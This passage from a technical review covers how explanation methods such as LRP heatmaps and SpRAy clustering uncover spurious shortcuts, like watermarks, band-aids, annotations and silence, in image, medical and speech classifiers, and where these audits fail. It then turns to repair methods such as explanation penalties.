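Changing a game can also reveal an agent's weaknesses without heatmaps. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, introduced HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games. Agents trained with several algorithms did much worse on simplified versions of the games, while people did not, and the researchers attribute this to shortcuts. But when a modification changes several things at once, the lower score doesn't identify the shortcut. An auditor can use heatmaps to choose a single object to change, as Beylier and colleagues did with the bricks.

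## Later finds in image collections, medical data and models trained without labels

PASCAL VOC 2007 is small and old, so the source tag and the padded borders could have been peculiar to it. ImageNet is a better test because it has over a million training images and many developers start from a network trained on it. Anders and colleagues applied SpRAy to the LRP heatmaps of VGG16, the ImageNet classifier in which they had found the laptop lids and the bare upper bodies, and identified a series of artifacts.

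### Watermarks and mannequins in ImageNet

Some of the groups they found were:

- garbage trucks with a watermark in the bottom left corner
- cartons with Chinese characters across the middle of the picture, and a second watermark in Latin letters at the bottom right
- stoles (shawls worn around the shoulders) on mannequins, where the relevance lay on the mannequin's head
- jigsaw puzzles with the outlines of puzzle pieces laid over an ordinary picture

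The researchers measured how much the predictions depended on these artifacts by copying each one onto every validation image from 100 of the classes. A network that relied on the Chinese characters alone would label every image "carton", and its accuracy would fall to about 1%.

Accuracy collapsed with the jigsaw pattern and fell clearly with the Chinese characters. The garbage truck watermark made only a slight difference, which surprised the researchers. The Latin watermark also had little effect, perhaps because it appears in many classes and is so close to the edge that cropping during training often removed it.

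The jigsaw pattern had the largest effect but is the least convincing artifact. A photograph of a panda with puzzle pieces drawn over it looks like a jigsaw puzzle to a person too, and Anders and colleagues admit that in many of these images nothing else identifies the class. The Chinese characters are a better example, since they have nothing to do with cardboard. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) later identified them too, by dividing a network's activations into several parts and finding one that corresponded to the characters. This part separated images that triggered the Clever Hans strategy from the others with an AUROC of 0.909, meaning it ranked an image that triggered the strategy above one that didn't about 91% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

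Nobody can paste a mannequin's head onto a picture as easily as a watermark, because it looks different in every photograph. For such cases the researchers used a concept activation vector, a direction in a network's internal activations that stands for one concept. They trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with and without the mannequin, took the direction that best told them apart, and mixed it into the activations of other images. At one middle layer, the average score for the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and the score for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. (They had divided each image's scores by the largest, so 1 is the maximum.)

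### Band-aids next to moles

The same team used this test on ISIC 2019, a collection of photographs of skin lesions. Some photographs show a colourful band-aid next to the lesion, all of them in the largest class, melanocytic nevus (a benign mole). SpRAy did not uncover this problem, which was already widely known. A model that takes a band-aid as evidence of a harmless mole could miss a cancer that has one beside it.

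Anders and colleagues trained VGG16 on these photographs, and it reached 82.15% accuracy on images they had held back. They then mixed the band-aid direction into the activations of a late layer. The average probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11, while the probability of "melanocytic nevus" rose from 0.51 to 0.94. (About half the images do show such moles, so the 0.11 is presumably an average over the rest.)

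These numbers don't measure the effect of a real band-aid. The test replaced half of each activation with the artificial direction, which may be a much stronger signal than a band-aid at the edge of a photograph. It also used the training images. LRP heatmaps confirmed that the direction represented band-aids at this layer, though at an earlier layer it had also partly captured the moles. So the network treats band-aids as evidence for a mole, but the test doesn't show how many melanomas it would miss because of them. Pasting band-aids into photographs of melanomas would give a more useful number.

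A model that classified faces as male or female had a similar fault. It was right 94.02% of the time on Adience, a collection of everyday photographs of faces, but it associated shirt collars with men. Mixing in the collar direction raised the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94. The direction was less clean here because it also captured uncovered ears, so the increase can't be attributed to collars alone.

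### Faults in models trained without labels

All these classifiers learned from labelled images. Many newer systems start with a model that learned from unlabelled data and turns each image into a representation, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. Developers then train small classifiers on these representations for their own tasks. If the representations contain strong signals from watermarks but little information about lungs, every classifier built on them has that flaw from the start, and its developer may never have seen the data that caused it.

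Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such faults with BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains a model's similarity score for two images by dividing it among pairs of features, one from each image. If both images have text in a corner and most of the relevance falls on the pair of texts, the score comes mainly from the text. BiLRP needs neither class labels nor a particular task. The researchers did not use SpRAy.

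Their medical example imitates the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few X-rays of patients were available. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), taken before the disease existed, with 535 from a newer collection on GitHub that included COVID cases. PubMedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images, supplied the representations, and a classifier trained on these reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on images with and without COVID.)

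The classifier got every NIH image right. On the GitHub images its balanced accuracy was only 75.2%, and it reported COVID in 40% of the patients who didn't have it. These figures imply that it found about 90% of the real cases, so its main fault was false alarms. In the pairs of COVID images that the researchers examined with BiLRP, the similarity came from written annotations on the X-rays, which suggests a reason for this fault. Such text could help the classifier tell GitHub images from NIH ones, but not patients with COVID from those without it in the GitHub collection.

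The gap between the collections is solid evidence that the 88.6% figure was misleading. The evidence linking this gap to the annotations is weaker, because a few explained pairs aren't enough to determine how many of the false alarms came from text. Erasing the text and rerunning the classifier would show how many did.

The researchers also tested three general-purpose models on two small tasks using ordinary photographs from ImageNet. One was to tell apart eight kinds of truck, and the other 16 kinds of fish. To identify garbage trucks, CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with their captions, relied on a logo in the lower left corner of the photographs, similar to the watermark that SpRAy had found with VGG16. SimCLR and BarlowTwins relied on the truck itself. In the fish task, all three models responded to people in the photographs and hardly at all to the fish. Relying on people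 helps a classifier if some species appear with them more often than others.

The researchers then changed the test data so that the logo or the person no longer indicated the class. The table also includes their factory inspection example, scored by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and task | Change to the test data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trucks | a logo on every image | 85.0% | 80.5% |
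| SimCLR, fish | only images with people, classes rebalanced | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| BarlowTwins, fish | only images with people, classes rebalanced | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| D2Neighbors, factory defects | smoother resizing of the images | 0.92 | 0.80 |

A network trained with labels was generally more stable under the same changes, which counts against the explanation that photographs with people in them are harder to classify, for instance because the fish is smaller. The losses are between 4 and 8 points, so these classifiers still recognised most trucks and fish by valid features.

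Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the faults mainly to how the models learn. Captions often mention the text on a sign or who is in a picture, so CLIP benefits from reading text and recognising faces. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to give similar representations to different crops of one photograph, and a person in the middle appears in most of the crops. This explanation is plausible, but CLIP was also trained on a different collection of images, so comparing it with the other two doesn't separate the effects of method and data.

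The claim that a fault in one representation spreads to many applications rests more on reasoning than on test results. The reasoning is sound, because a classifier can't be expected to recover information about fish that the representation has mostly discarded. CLIP had a problem in both tasks tested, with text in one and faces in the other, but two tasks are too few to show how often the fault would matter in practice.

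### A factory inspector that relies on noise

The last row of the table concerns anomaly detection, in which a model trains only on flawless products and must then detect defective ones. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) described Clever Hans effects in such models, although Kauffmann and colleagues call their later study the first to show them in unsupervised learning. The 2020 paper compared heatmaps with human markings of the actual defects and found that every model examined relied on the wrong pixels in at least some cases.

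D2Neighbors is a very simple model of this kind. It compares a new image with each flawless one by summing the squared differences between their pixels. The anomaly score is roughly the sum for the most similar flawless image. D2Neighbors reached F1 scores above 0.9 on five of the 15 product categories in MVTec-AD, a public collection of factory images.

In the LRP heatmaps, most of the relevance fell on the real defects, but a noticeable share fell on the background. The researchers then rewrote each image as a sum of coarse and fine patterns and computed each pattern's relevance. The background's share came mostly from the finest patterns, the kind of grain that depends on how software shrinks a picture.

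An invented example shows how grain can matter so much. Suppose a scratch changes 100 pixels by 0.5 each, while grain changes 50,000 background pixels by only 0.02 each. The totals depend on the power to which the model raises each difference:

| Power | Contribution of the scratch | Contribution of the background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 2 (D2Neighbors) | 25 | 20 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 0.008 |

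With squares, the scratch adds 25 to the total and the grain adds 20. If smoother resizing halves the grain, its contribution drops to 5 and the total falls from 45 to 30. A factory that rejects everything above 35 would then no longer catch the scratch.

The experiment also showed this pattern. When the researchers switched to a resizing method that smooths the picture, D2Neighbors missed 26% of the defective products instead of 4%, even though the images had improved. As in the table, a version with plain differences got worse by a larger amount, and one with fourth powers by a smaller amount. PatchCore, a far more sophisticated detector, also got noticeably worse.

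Some of this loss might be easy to undo. In the example, a flawless product's score also drops, from 20 to 5, so a new threshold of 20 would catch the scratch again. But the factory would first have to notice that it needed a new threshold, and it would get no alert about the defective products it was missing.

### Silence in recordings of patients

Researchers can also look for spurious features by hiding the part of the input that ought to matter. If a model still does well, something in the rest of the input must correlate with the label. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) mention a study of COVID X-rays in which covering the lungs made no difference to some models. In another study they mention, a classifier detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of recordings alone. Jouaiti and Ma looked for the same problem in five widely used collections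 of clinical speech.

They used software to cut out everything it classified as speech, joined the remaining pieces and trained a classifier on them. They compared it with a classifier trained on the full recordings, and no speaker appeared in both the training and test sets. They described the sound in three ways: with a set of 6,373 acoustic measurements, a smaller set of 88, and the representations of wav2vec 2.0, a speech model. Each cell in the table gives the weighted F1 score for the full recording, then for silence.

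| Collection | What the classifier predicts | 6,373 measurements | 88 measurements | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | dysarthria (impaired control of speech muscles) | 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | depression | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.66 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.87 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.74 / 0.46 |
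| UCLASS | where the recording was made | 0.76 / 0.83 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.89 |

Jouaiti and Ma's conclusion that silence often did as well as speech across all the datasets is too broad. In MDVR-KCL, silence did much worse than speech and was close to guessing, as one would hope. Its score rose to 0.87 after noise reduction with the largest set of measurements, but only about seven of the collection's 37 speakers were in the test set, so one or two of them could change the score a lot. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so the classifier predicted the recording site instead of a diagnosis, and background noise is a valid clue to the site. The UCLASS result still shows that these measurements carry information about the room or the equipment.

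The depression scores are hard to interpret because Jouaiti and Ma don't give a chance level. Of the 275 people interviewed, 66 were depressed, so a program that always answered "not depressed" would get a weighted F1 of about 0.66 on that group. Several of the scores are no better, so it is unclear whether the classifiers learned much from either speech or silence in this collection.

TORGO is the most worrying case, since silence always gave higher scores than the full recording. Measures of loudness influenced the classifier most, according to Shapley values, which estimate each measurement's contribution by comparing predictions with and without it. Loudness could reflect how far a patient sat from the microphone. But after the researchers made all recordings equally loud, silence still scored 0.92, so something else, which they haven't identified, must also separate the groups. The collection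 has only 15 speakers, about three of them in the test set. The software could also have mistaken quiet or slurred speech for silence, in which case some of the "silence" would contain real symptoms.

A classifier trained on silence shows that the recordings contain a shortcut, but not that a classifier trained on full recordings uses it. LRP addresses this question more directly because it analyses an existing model. One could also give the full-recording classifier patients' speech laid over background noise from healthy speakers' recordings.

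### A heart monitor that defaults to "normal"

In an electrocardiogram (ECG), the QRS complex is the sharp spike that appears just before the heart's main chambers contract. A wide spike can indicate heart disease. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to distinguish narrow spikes (85 milliseconds or less) from wide ones (105 milliseconds or more). It classified 95.03% of the test recordings correctly. The researchers left out spikes between 85 and 105 milliseconds, so the network would presumably do worse on a normal mix of patients.

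An ordinary LRP heatmap highlighted the tall parts of the trace, which showed little about width. The researchers therefore built a dictionary of 300,000 standard waveforms of known width and position, and expressed each ten-second recording as a sum of up to 150 of them, plus a remainder. They then used LRP's basic rule to divide the relevance of each instant among the waveforms that made up the trace there.

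The network mainly checked for wide spikes and classified recordings as "narrow" if it didn't find any, whether or not it had detected narrow ones. Schnake and colleagues reasoned that noise would hide wide spikes and make the network report a normal heartbeat. When they added random noise to the recordings, moderate levels shifted the scores towards "narrow", as expected, but extreme levels reversed the shift.

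This network isn't strictly a Clever Hans predictor, because it should use the width of the spike. Its fault is that it treats missing evidence as a sign that the patient is healthy. That matters for watches and other wearable monitors, whose recordings are noisy whenever the wearer moves. The case is impressive because the researchers predicted the failure from the explanation before they tested it. They report the shift in the scores, but not how many patients with prolonged spikes the network would miss.

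### How common such faults are

Researchers planted some of the artifacts in this literature themselves, such as the coloured digits, the grey patch on aeroplanes and the watermarks that Schnake and colleagues added to handwritten sixes to test a removal method. These experiments can show whether a method finds or removes a known fault, but not how often faults arise on their own.

Most of the evidence comes from artifacts in real data. Several methods have now found examples in ImageNet, skin photographs, faces, chest X-rays and probably speech, so the horse photographs were not an isolated case. ImageNet alone had more examples than PASCAL VOC.

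None of these studies includes evidence from systems in actual use. Kauffmann and colleagues label some of their results "deployed", but they changed the resizing in their own experiment, and the noise in the ECG recordings was also artificial. This lack of evidence is only weak evidence that such failures don't happen, because academic researchers mostly work with public datasets, and a factory or hospital that discovers a faulty model has little reason to publish the fact.

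The published cases can't be used to estimate how often models are right for the wrong reason, because researchers write papers about a network that relied on a watermark and seldom about the classes in which they found nothing. The closest to an unselected sample is a check by Anders and colleagues, who inspected 63 random ImageNet classes by hand and occasionally found likely artifacts. However, they judged only whether an artifact was present, not how much the network relied on it. The 2020 study of anomaly detectors found faults in every model. The two results are compatible, since a model can use the wrong pixels on some images even if few classes contain an obvious artifact.

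Estimating a rate would require choosing the models and datasets before knowing the results, running the same test on each, and publishing every result, including those that passed. Jouaiti and Ma came closer to this than most because they published the results for all five of their collections, including MDVR-KCL, but five is far too few.

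## When heatmaps and clusters miss the shortcut

An audit may find no faults because the model is sound or because the audit missed them. It is hard to tell which with real data, since nobody has a complete list of the spurious features in a dataset. Some researchers therefore plant a spurious feature themselves, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether an explanation method reveals it.

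### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who has to approve a network that grades knee arthritis from X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag.

They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection, they added a text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the added feature, they put it on images that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted how many the network then reassigned to the class that had the feature in training. They called a network "spurious" if it reassigned more than 85% of the images, and "normal" if it reassigned fewer than 10% for every feature and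 class.

They tested four kinds of heatmap: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one) and Guided Backprop (which drops negative gradients when passing them back through the ReLUs). They also tested influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction, and TCAV, which uses a concept activation vector to measure how much a class depends on a concept the auditor chooses. They did not test LRP or cluster any heatmaps, so the study is not a direct test of SpRAy.

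The table gives the lowest and highest average similarity (SSIM) across the three collections and four kinds of heatmap. SSIM is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The "ideal map" highlights only the planted feature.

| Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on images with the feature, and the ideal map | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Normal model on images with the feature, and the ideal map | 0.41–0.81 | not given |
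| Spurious and normal models on images without the feature | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |

An auditor who suspects the tag and explains tagged images for the right class will usually see it highlighted. The blur scored badly even in this easy situation. (An appendix table lists much higher values for blurred hand X-rays, from 0.49 to 0.92, on what appears to be the same measure, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

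The second row shows that heatmaps alone can mislead, because the normal models' heatmaps often highlighted the tag even though those models ignored it. For dog photographs and the plain gradient, the normal model's maps were closer to the ideal map than the spurious model's (0.76 against 0.71). The spurious model scored higher in the other 11 comparisons, sometimes only barely. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to edit the image, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horses, but it doesn't by itself show that the model uses the tag.

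The third row represents an auditor who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would give no warning, but their results don't establish this. They describe similarity values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, and for the tag, every method except Guided Backprop scored between 0.32 and 0.42, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. Heatmaps from two normal models trained from different starting weights might differ just as much, but the paper doesn't give that comparison.

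### What people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. About a quarter were machine-learning researchers or practitioners. Adebayo's team warned one group about possible spurious features and told the other group nothing. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
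|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the spurious model, though explanations made people more hesitant. The median rating was 3 with any type of explanation and 4 with predictions only. With a warning, only the TCAV group had a median below 3. TCAV tests concepts that people name, so it can help only if someone thinks of the tag first.

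LRP may also have this problem. Adebayo and colleagues cite a user study by Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) in which LRP heatmaps helped people understand an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images.

SpRAy should help with part of the problem, as it did with the padded borders, because it doesn't depend on the auditor picking the right images. But it can't group heatmaps of images the auditor doesn't have. A hospital that tests a purchased model on its own X-rays may have no images with the tag of the hospital that supplied the training data.

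### Information that people can't see

A shortcut might leave traces in heatmaps that people overlook. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to the 2022 study in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They trained a classifier to predict from an explanation whether the model had a shortcut. For each planted feature, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on the other 60 models, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

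With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on dSprites (simple flat shapes) and at least 98% of the time on 3dshapes (coloured solids in a room). On 3dshapes, it was as accurate on images that lacked the planted feature and belonged to other classes, even though the researchers could see nothing odd in those heatmaps.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity scores. When they replaced heatmaps with pure noise, the noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map, compared with 1.000 for perfect heatmaps. Their own classifier got 51% on the noise, which correctly shows that the noise contains no information.

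However, their classifier learned from 140 models, half of which had the same shortcut it later had to detect. The experiment shows that the heatmaps contain the information, at least for simple synthetic pictures, but an auditor with one model and no labelled examples can't extract it this way.

### How a shortcut stays hidden

A pixel heatmap shows only location, so it can't reveal a spurious feature that covers the object itself. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a skin lesion a score of 8 for "malignant", with 3 coming from the outline and 5 from a yellowish cast produced by one clinic's camera. If both contributions fall on the lesion, the heatmap looks like that of a sound model. The problem becomes visible only when the colour is corrected and the score drops to 3. A spurious texture can go unnoticed in the same way. A blur may be even harder to detect, since it consists of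 missing detail and leaves little for a heatmap to highlight.

Clustering heatmaps can't separate two strategies that put their relevance in the same place. Suppose two images each have a relevance of 8 in the same cell of the shrunken heatmap and 0 everywhere else. The distance between them is 0, so SpRAy treats them as the same strategy. If the 8 comes from two channels of a hidden layer, split 6 and 2 for one image and 1 and 7 for the other, their distance in that layer is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1.

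A rare strategy may have too few heatmaps to form a separate group, because some of each heatmap's k links must then go to the rest of the class. If a feature appears in every image of the class, all the heatmaps look alike and form one group, as they would for a sound model. SpRAy detects differences between images, so it won't reveal this shortcut unless the auditor inspects that group.

Shrinking the heatmaps can erase a small mark even if its relevance is high. A 20 × 20 grid over a 227 × 227 pixel image puts about 129 pixels in each cell. If a mark covers 25 of those pixels, each with a relevance of 1, and the other 104 average −0.24, the cell's total relevance is almost 0.

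These problems can combine. Delzer and Bender got usable labels from SpRAy for only five of nine dataset versions, even though they knew which feature to look for.

Finally, a heatmap can mislead the person reading it, because one that outlines the object looks convincing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several kinds of heatmap with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any model or training data, and the pictures looked strikingly similar. Someone who expects a model to use the shape of a bird could take either one as confirmation.

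### Whether the maps depend on the model

The edge detector raised a more basic doubt, because a heatmap that would look the same for an untrained network can't show what a trained one learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tested whether heatmaps depend on training by replacing a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and recomputing the heatmaps after each step. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise.

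Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer, changed in both tests, as they should. Guided Backprop barely reacted to random weights. The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on how one read the maps. The outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values vanished almost at once.

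The 2018 study didn't test LRP, but its mixed result for gradient times input also applies to LRP's epsilon rule in ReLU networks without biases. An auditor who looks at how bright the pixels in such a heatmap are, but not at whether they are red or blue, could mistake a heatmap from a random network for a real explanation.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested LRP and found that some of its rules lose information from the later layers, which decide between classes. The clearest case is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which passes on only positive shares. In the next table, relevance starts on one neuron for "cat" and on another for "dog", and passes down through layers of two neurons each. With positive shares, each neuron sends 60% to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other. With mixed shares, it sends 150% and −50%.

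| Layers passed | Cat, positive shares | Dog, positive shares | Cat, mixed shares | Dog, mixed shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 1.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 | 2.5, −1.5 | −1.5, 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 | 4.5, −3.5 | −3.5, 4.5 |

After three layers of positive shares, the explanations for "cat" and "dog" are nearly the same. Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens under fairly general conditions. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix turns every input into the same pattern, differing only in scale. For a picture with a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the heatmaps for the two classes were almost identical.

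How much this matters depends on the rule:

- **Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0:** the proof applies, and even a network with six layers showed the effect.
- **W-squared:** it never produces negative shares, so the proof applies here too.
- **Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1:** the proof doesn't cover negative shares, but the heatmaps still converged in the two large networks tested, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.
- **Basic rule:** no convergence, because it behaves like a gradient.
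- **Basic rule for the fully connected layers, alpha-beta for the convolutional ones:** a partial remedy. In VGG-16, the later layers could make whole regions stronger or weaker but couldn't change which details stood out within them. In ResNet-50, the problem remained.

This criticism doesn't apply to the source tag because the Fisher vector classifier is not a deep network. The heatmaps that revealed the padded borders used α = 2 and β = −1, but the score also changed with different borders, and that evidence doesn't depend on LRP. The criticism applies more to the Atari heatmaps because they combined α = 1 and β = 0 with the w-squared rule. The rise in relevance on the tunnel could still reflect what the early layers had learned, but those heatmaps may reveal little about why the agent chose one action over another.

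Sixt and colleagues suggest two reasons why so few people had noticed. Nobody knows what the correct heatmap looks like, so it's easy to blame the network for a strange one. The usual image datasets also show one kind of object per picture, so a heatmap that highlights the object looks right.

### The case against the randomisation test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replied that randomising weights is a poor way to rank methods. Five of the six researchers also co-wrote the paper that introduced LRP, so they were not neutral, but others can check the proofs and experiments that support their argument.

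They began by blurring the patches that each method rated highest in 1,000 ImageNet pictures and measuring how much the network's score fell. In this test, Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did clearly better than the three gradient methods, but they did worse when the researchers randomised the weights, so the two results conflicted.

A method that outputs random noise can pass the randomisation test, because two maps of noise have almost nothing in common and the method therefore appears perfectly sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an undeserved advantage on this test.

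The other reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers hardly respond to the surface of a lake, the lake stays irrelevant whatever the weights above them are. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose the neurons for one region are ten times as active as those for another region of the same size. Binder and colleagues' formula gives the weaker region only about a 3% chance of contributing more to a neuron with random weights. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When the researchers randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should have stayed similar too.

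This is a good argument against using the test to rank methods. It doesn't refute the finding about positive-only rules, because comparing the heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" requires no random weights, and noise can't explain why two maps are nearly identical. The blurring test also has a weakness, because in a picture with one object, a method can do well just by finding the object, even if it ignores the layers that classify it. Binder and colleagues accept that a heatmap should change when the model's behaviour does, and they would keep randomisation as a yes-or-no check.

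Other results also depended on the set-up. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backprop passed a version of the test in which each picture contained several objects but only one determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reported that the outcome varied with how researchers chose the random weights.

The dispute was still unresolved in 2026. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still used the randomisation test to support a new design. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposed that heatmaps made with modified backward rules show which input information the network used, but not how much each input counted. That could explain why such heatmaps find spurious features yet barely change when the weights are randomised. *Local Additive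 Feature Attribution* (2026) traced many failures to choices that papers leave unstated, including modified backward rules such as Guided Backprop. For LRP, it is sensible to conclude that praise or criticism of one rule does not carry over to the others, so an audit report should name the rule used for each layer.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) also apply the Clever Hans argument to a method that describes a language model's activations in English. They argue that rebuilding an activation from its description doesn't show that the description is true.

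### Signs of a miss and what to try

Most of these failures leave a sign that an auditor can look for.

| Failure | Sign | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A colour cast or texture covers the object | Heatmaps look sensible, but recolouring the image changes the score | Cluster relevances from a hidden layer; keep the colour channels separate |
| Two strategies use the same place | Images in one group react differently to the same edit | Compute relevance for each channel |
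| A strategy is rare | A few heatmaps are far from even their nearest neighbours | Use a smaller k or DBSCAN; inspect the outliers |
| Every image of the class has the feature | One group, and lower accuracy on images from another source | Open the group anyway; add images without the feature |
| Shrinking erases a small mark | The groups change with a finer grid | Add up positive and negative relevance separately |
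| The audited images lack the feature | They come from a different source than the training images | Compute heatmaps for the training images too |
| The rule ignores later layers | Heatmaps for two classes in one image are nearly identical | Use the basic or epsilon rule and compare |
| The reader sees what they expect | Two people working separately disagree about a heatmap | Predict the effect of an edit before making it |

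Testing a model on edited images lets an auditor estimate how often an edit would change the model's labels, even if no labels change in the test. If an auditor pastes a tag onto 100 randomly chosen images and every label stays the same, the tag would probably change the label on fewer than 3% of such images. At a rate of 3%, all 100 labels would stay the same only about 5% of the time. A hundred unremarkable heatmaps don't support such an estimate. However, the estimate from edited images applies only to that tag, placed in that way.

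An auditor who suspects a feature can also compare accuracy on test images with and without it. For unsuspected features, the best option is a test set from another source, such as a different hospital or camera. Lower accuracy there suggests a problem but doesn't identify it, since the new images may simply be harder. Similar accuracy on both test sets can also mislead, because if both hospitals use the same scanner, a shortcut that depends on it will raise both scores.

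## Repairing the data or the model, and checking the repair

Once edited images have confirmed a shortcut, the auditor can repair the data, the training or the finished model. Repairing the data is the most direct option. For the horse classifier, the auditor could paint over the source tag in every tagged photograph, paste the tag onto photographs of other classes, or remove the tagged photographs, and then retrain the model. For the padded borders, the auditor could crop photographs instead of padding them.

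Removing a spurious feature from the data is harder when it isn't a separate object in the image. Nobody can paint over the size of a cell or a person's gender, and leaving images out may leave too little data if there are few to begin with. Researchers can instead keep the images and try to make the model ignore the feature.

### Penalising wrong explanations

An expert who looks at a heatmap can mark the areas that the model shouldn't have used. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, turned such marks into a penalty during training. Their loss, the quantity that training reduces, has three parts:

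loss = label errors + λ₁ · Σ(A · gradient)² + λ₂ · Σ(weight)²

A is 1 in the areas the expert marked as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, so the middle part grows when the output is sensitive to something in a marked area. The last part keeps the weights small, as in much ordinary training. In the small network with a horse and a tag, the gradient for the tag was 4. If the penalty used that gradient directly, marking the tag would add 4² = 16 times λ₁ to the loss, and training could reduce this only by making the score less sensitive to the tag. (The researchers actually use gradients of log-probabilities at the last convolutional layer, not at the pixels.)

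The main example is a network that looks for a leaf disease in sugar beet. The leaf samples lay on agar, a nutrient gel, and the network used the agar to tell infected from healthy samples. The researchers penalised the network for using the agar and tested it with and without the penalty on hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than a colour photograph. The table gives the balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%.

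| Test images | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with the average of the areas without leaf | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

Tests with replaced backgrounds show that the unrepaired network did no better than chance when one kind of background was missing, although the repair seems harmful when judged on the original images. These tests are also needed because a small gradient only means that slight changes to the background have little effect, and the output could still change a lot if the background disappeared. The penalty worked less well with ordinary colour images, where the network still based some decisions on the background.

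Schramowski and colleagues also tried adding data. They used small images of clothes with decoy pixels that gave away the label in training, and a network trained on these got 97% of the training images right but only 48% of the test images. Adding one copy of each training image with randomised decoy pixels raised the test accuracy to 82%, and adding three copies raised it to 85%. Training with the penalty also reached 85%. They simulated a user who marked every decoy correctly, so accuracy would probably be somewhat lower with a real user.

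After repair, a network that had learned the source tag from PASCAL VOC 2007 no longer highlighted the tag in its heatmaps, but its test accuracy on five classes fell from 78% to 73%. Part of this drop could be harmless, since the tag had helped the network classify tagged horses. But if horses made up a fifth of the images, tagged horses would be only about 4% of all images, so misclassifying every one would explain only about 4 of the 5 points lost. The penalty used in the repair may therefore have removed some useful evidence as well. The original test set isn't enough to determine this, because the tag is still correlated with horses in it.

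### Removing a direction from the activations

Marking an area works for a tag or a background, but not for a feature that covers the object itself. Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which Anders and colleagues introduced in their study of ImageNet artifacts, instead works on the network's internal activations and represents the spurious feature with a concept activation vector.

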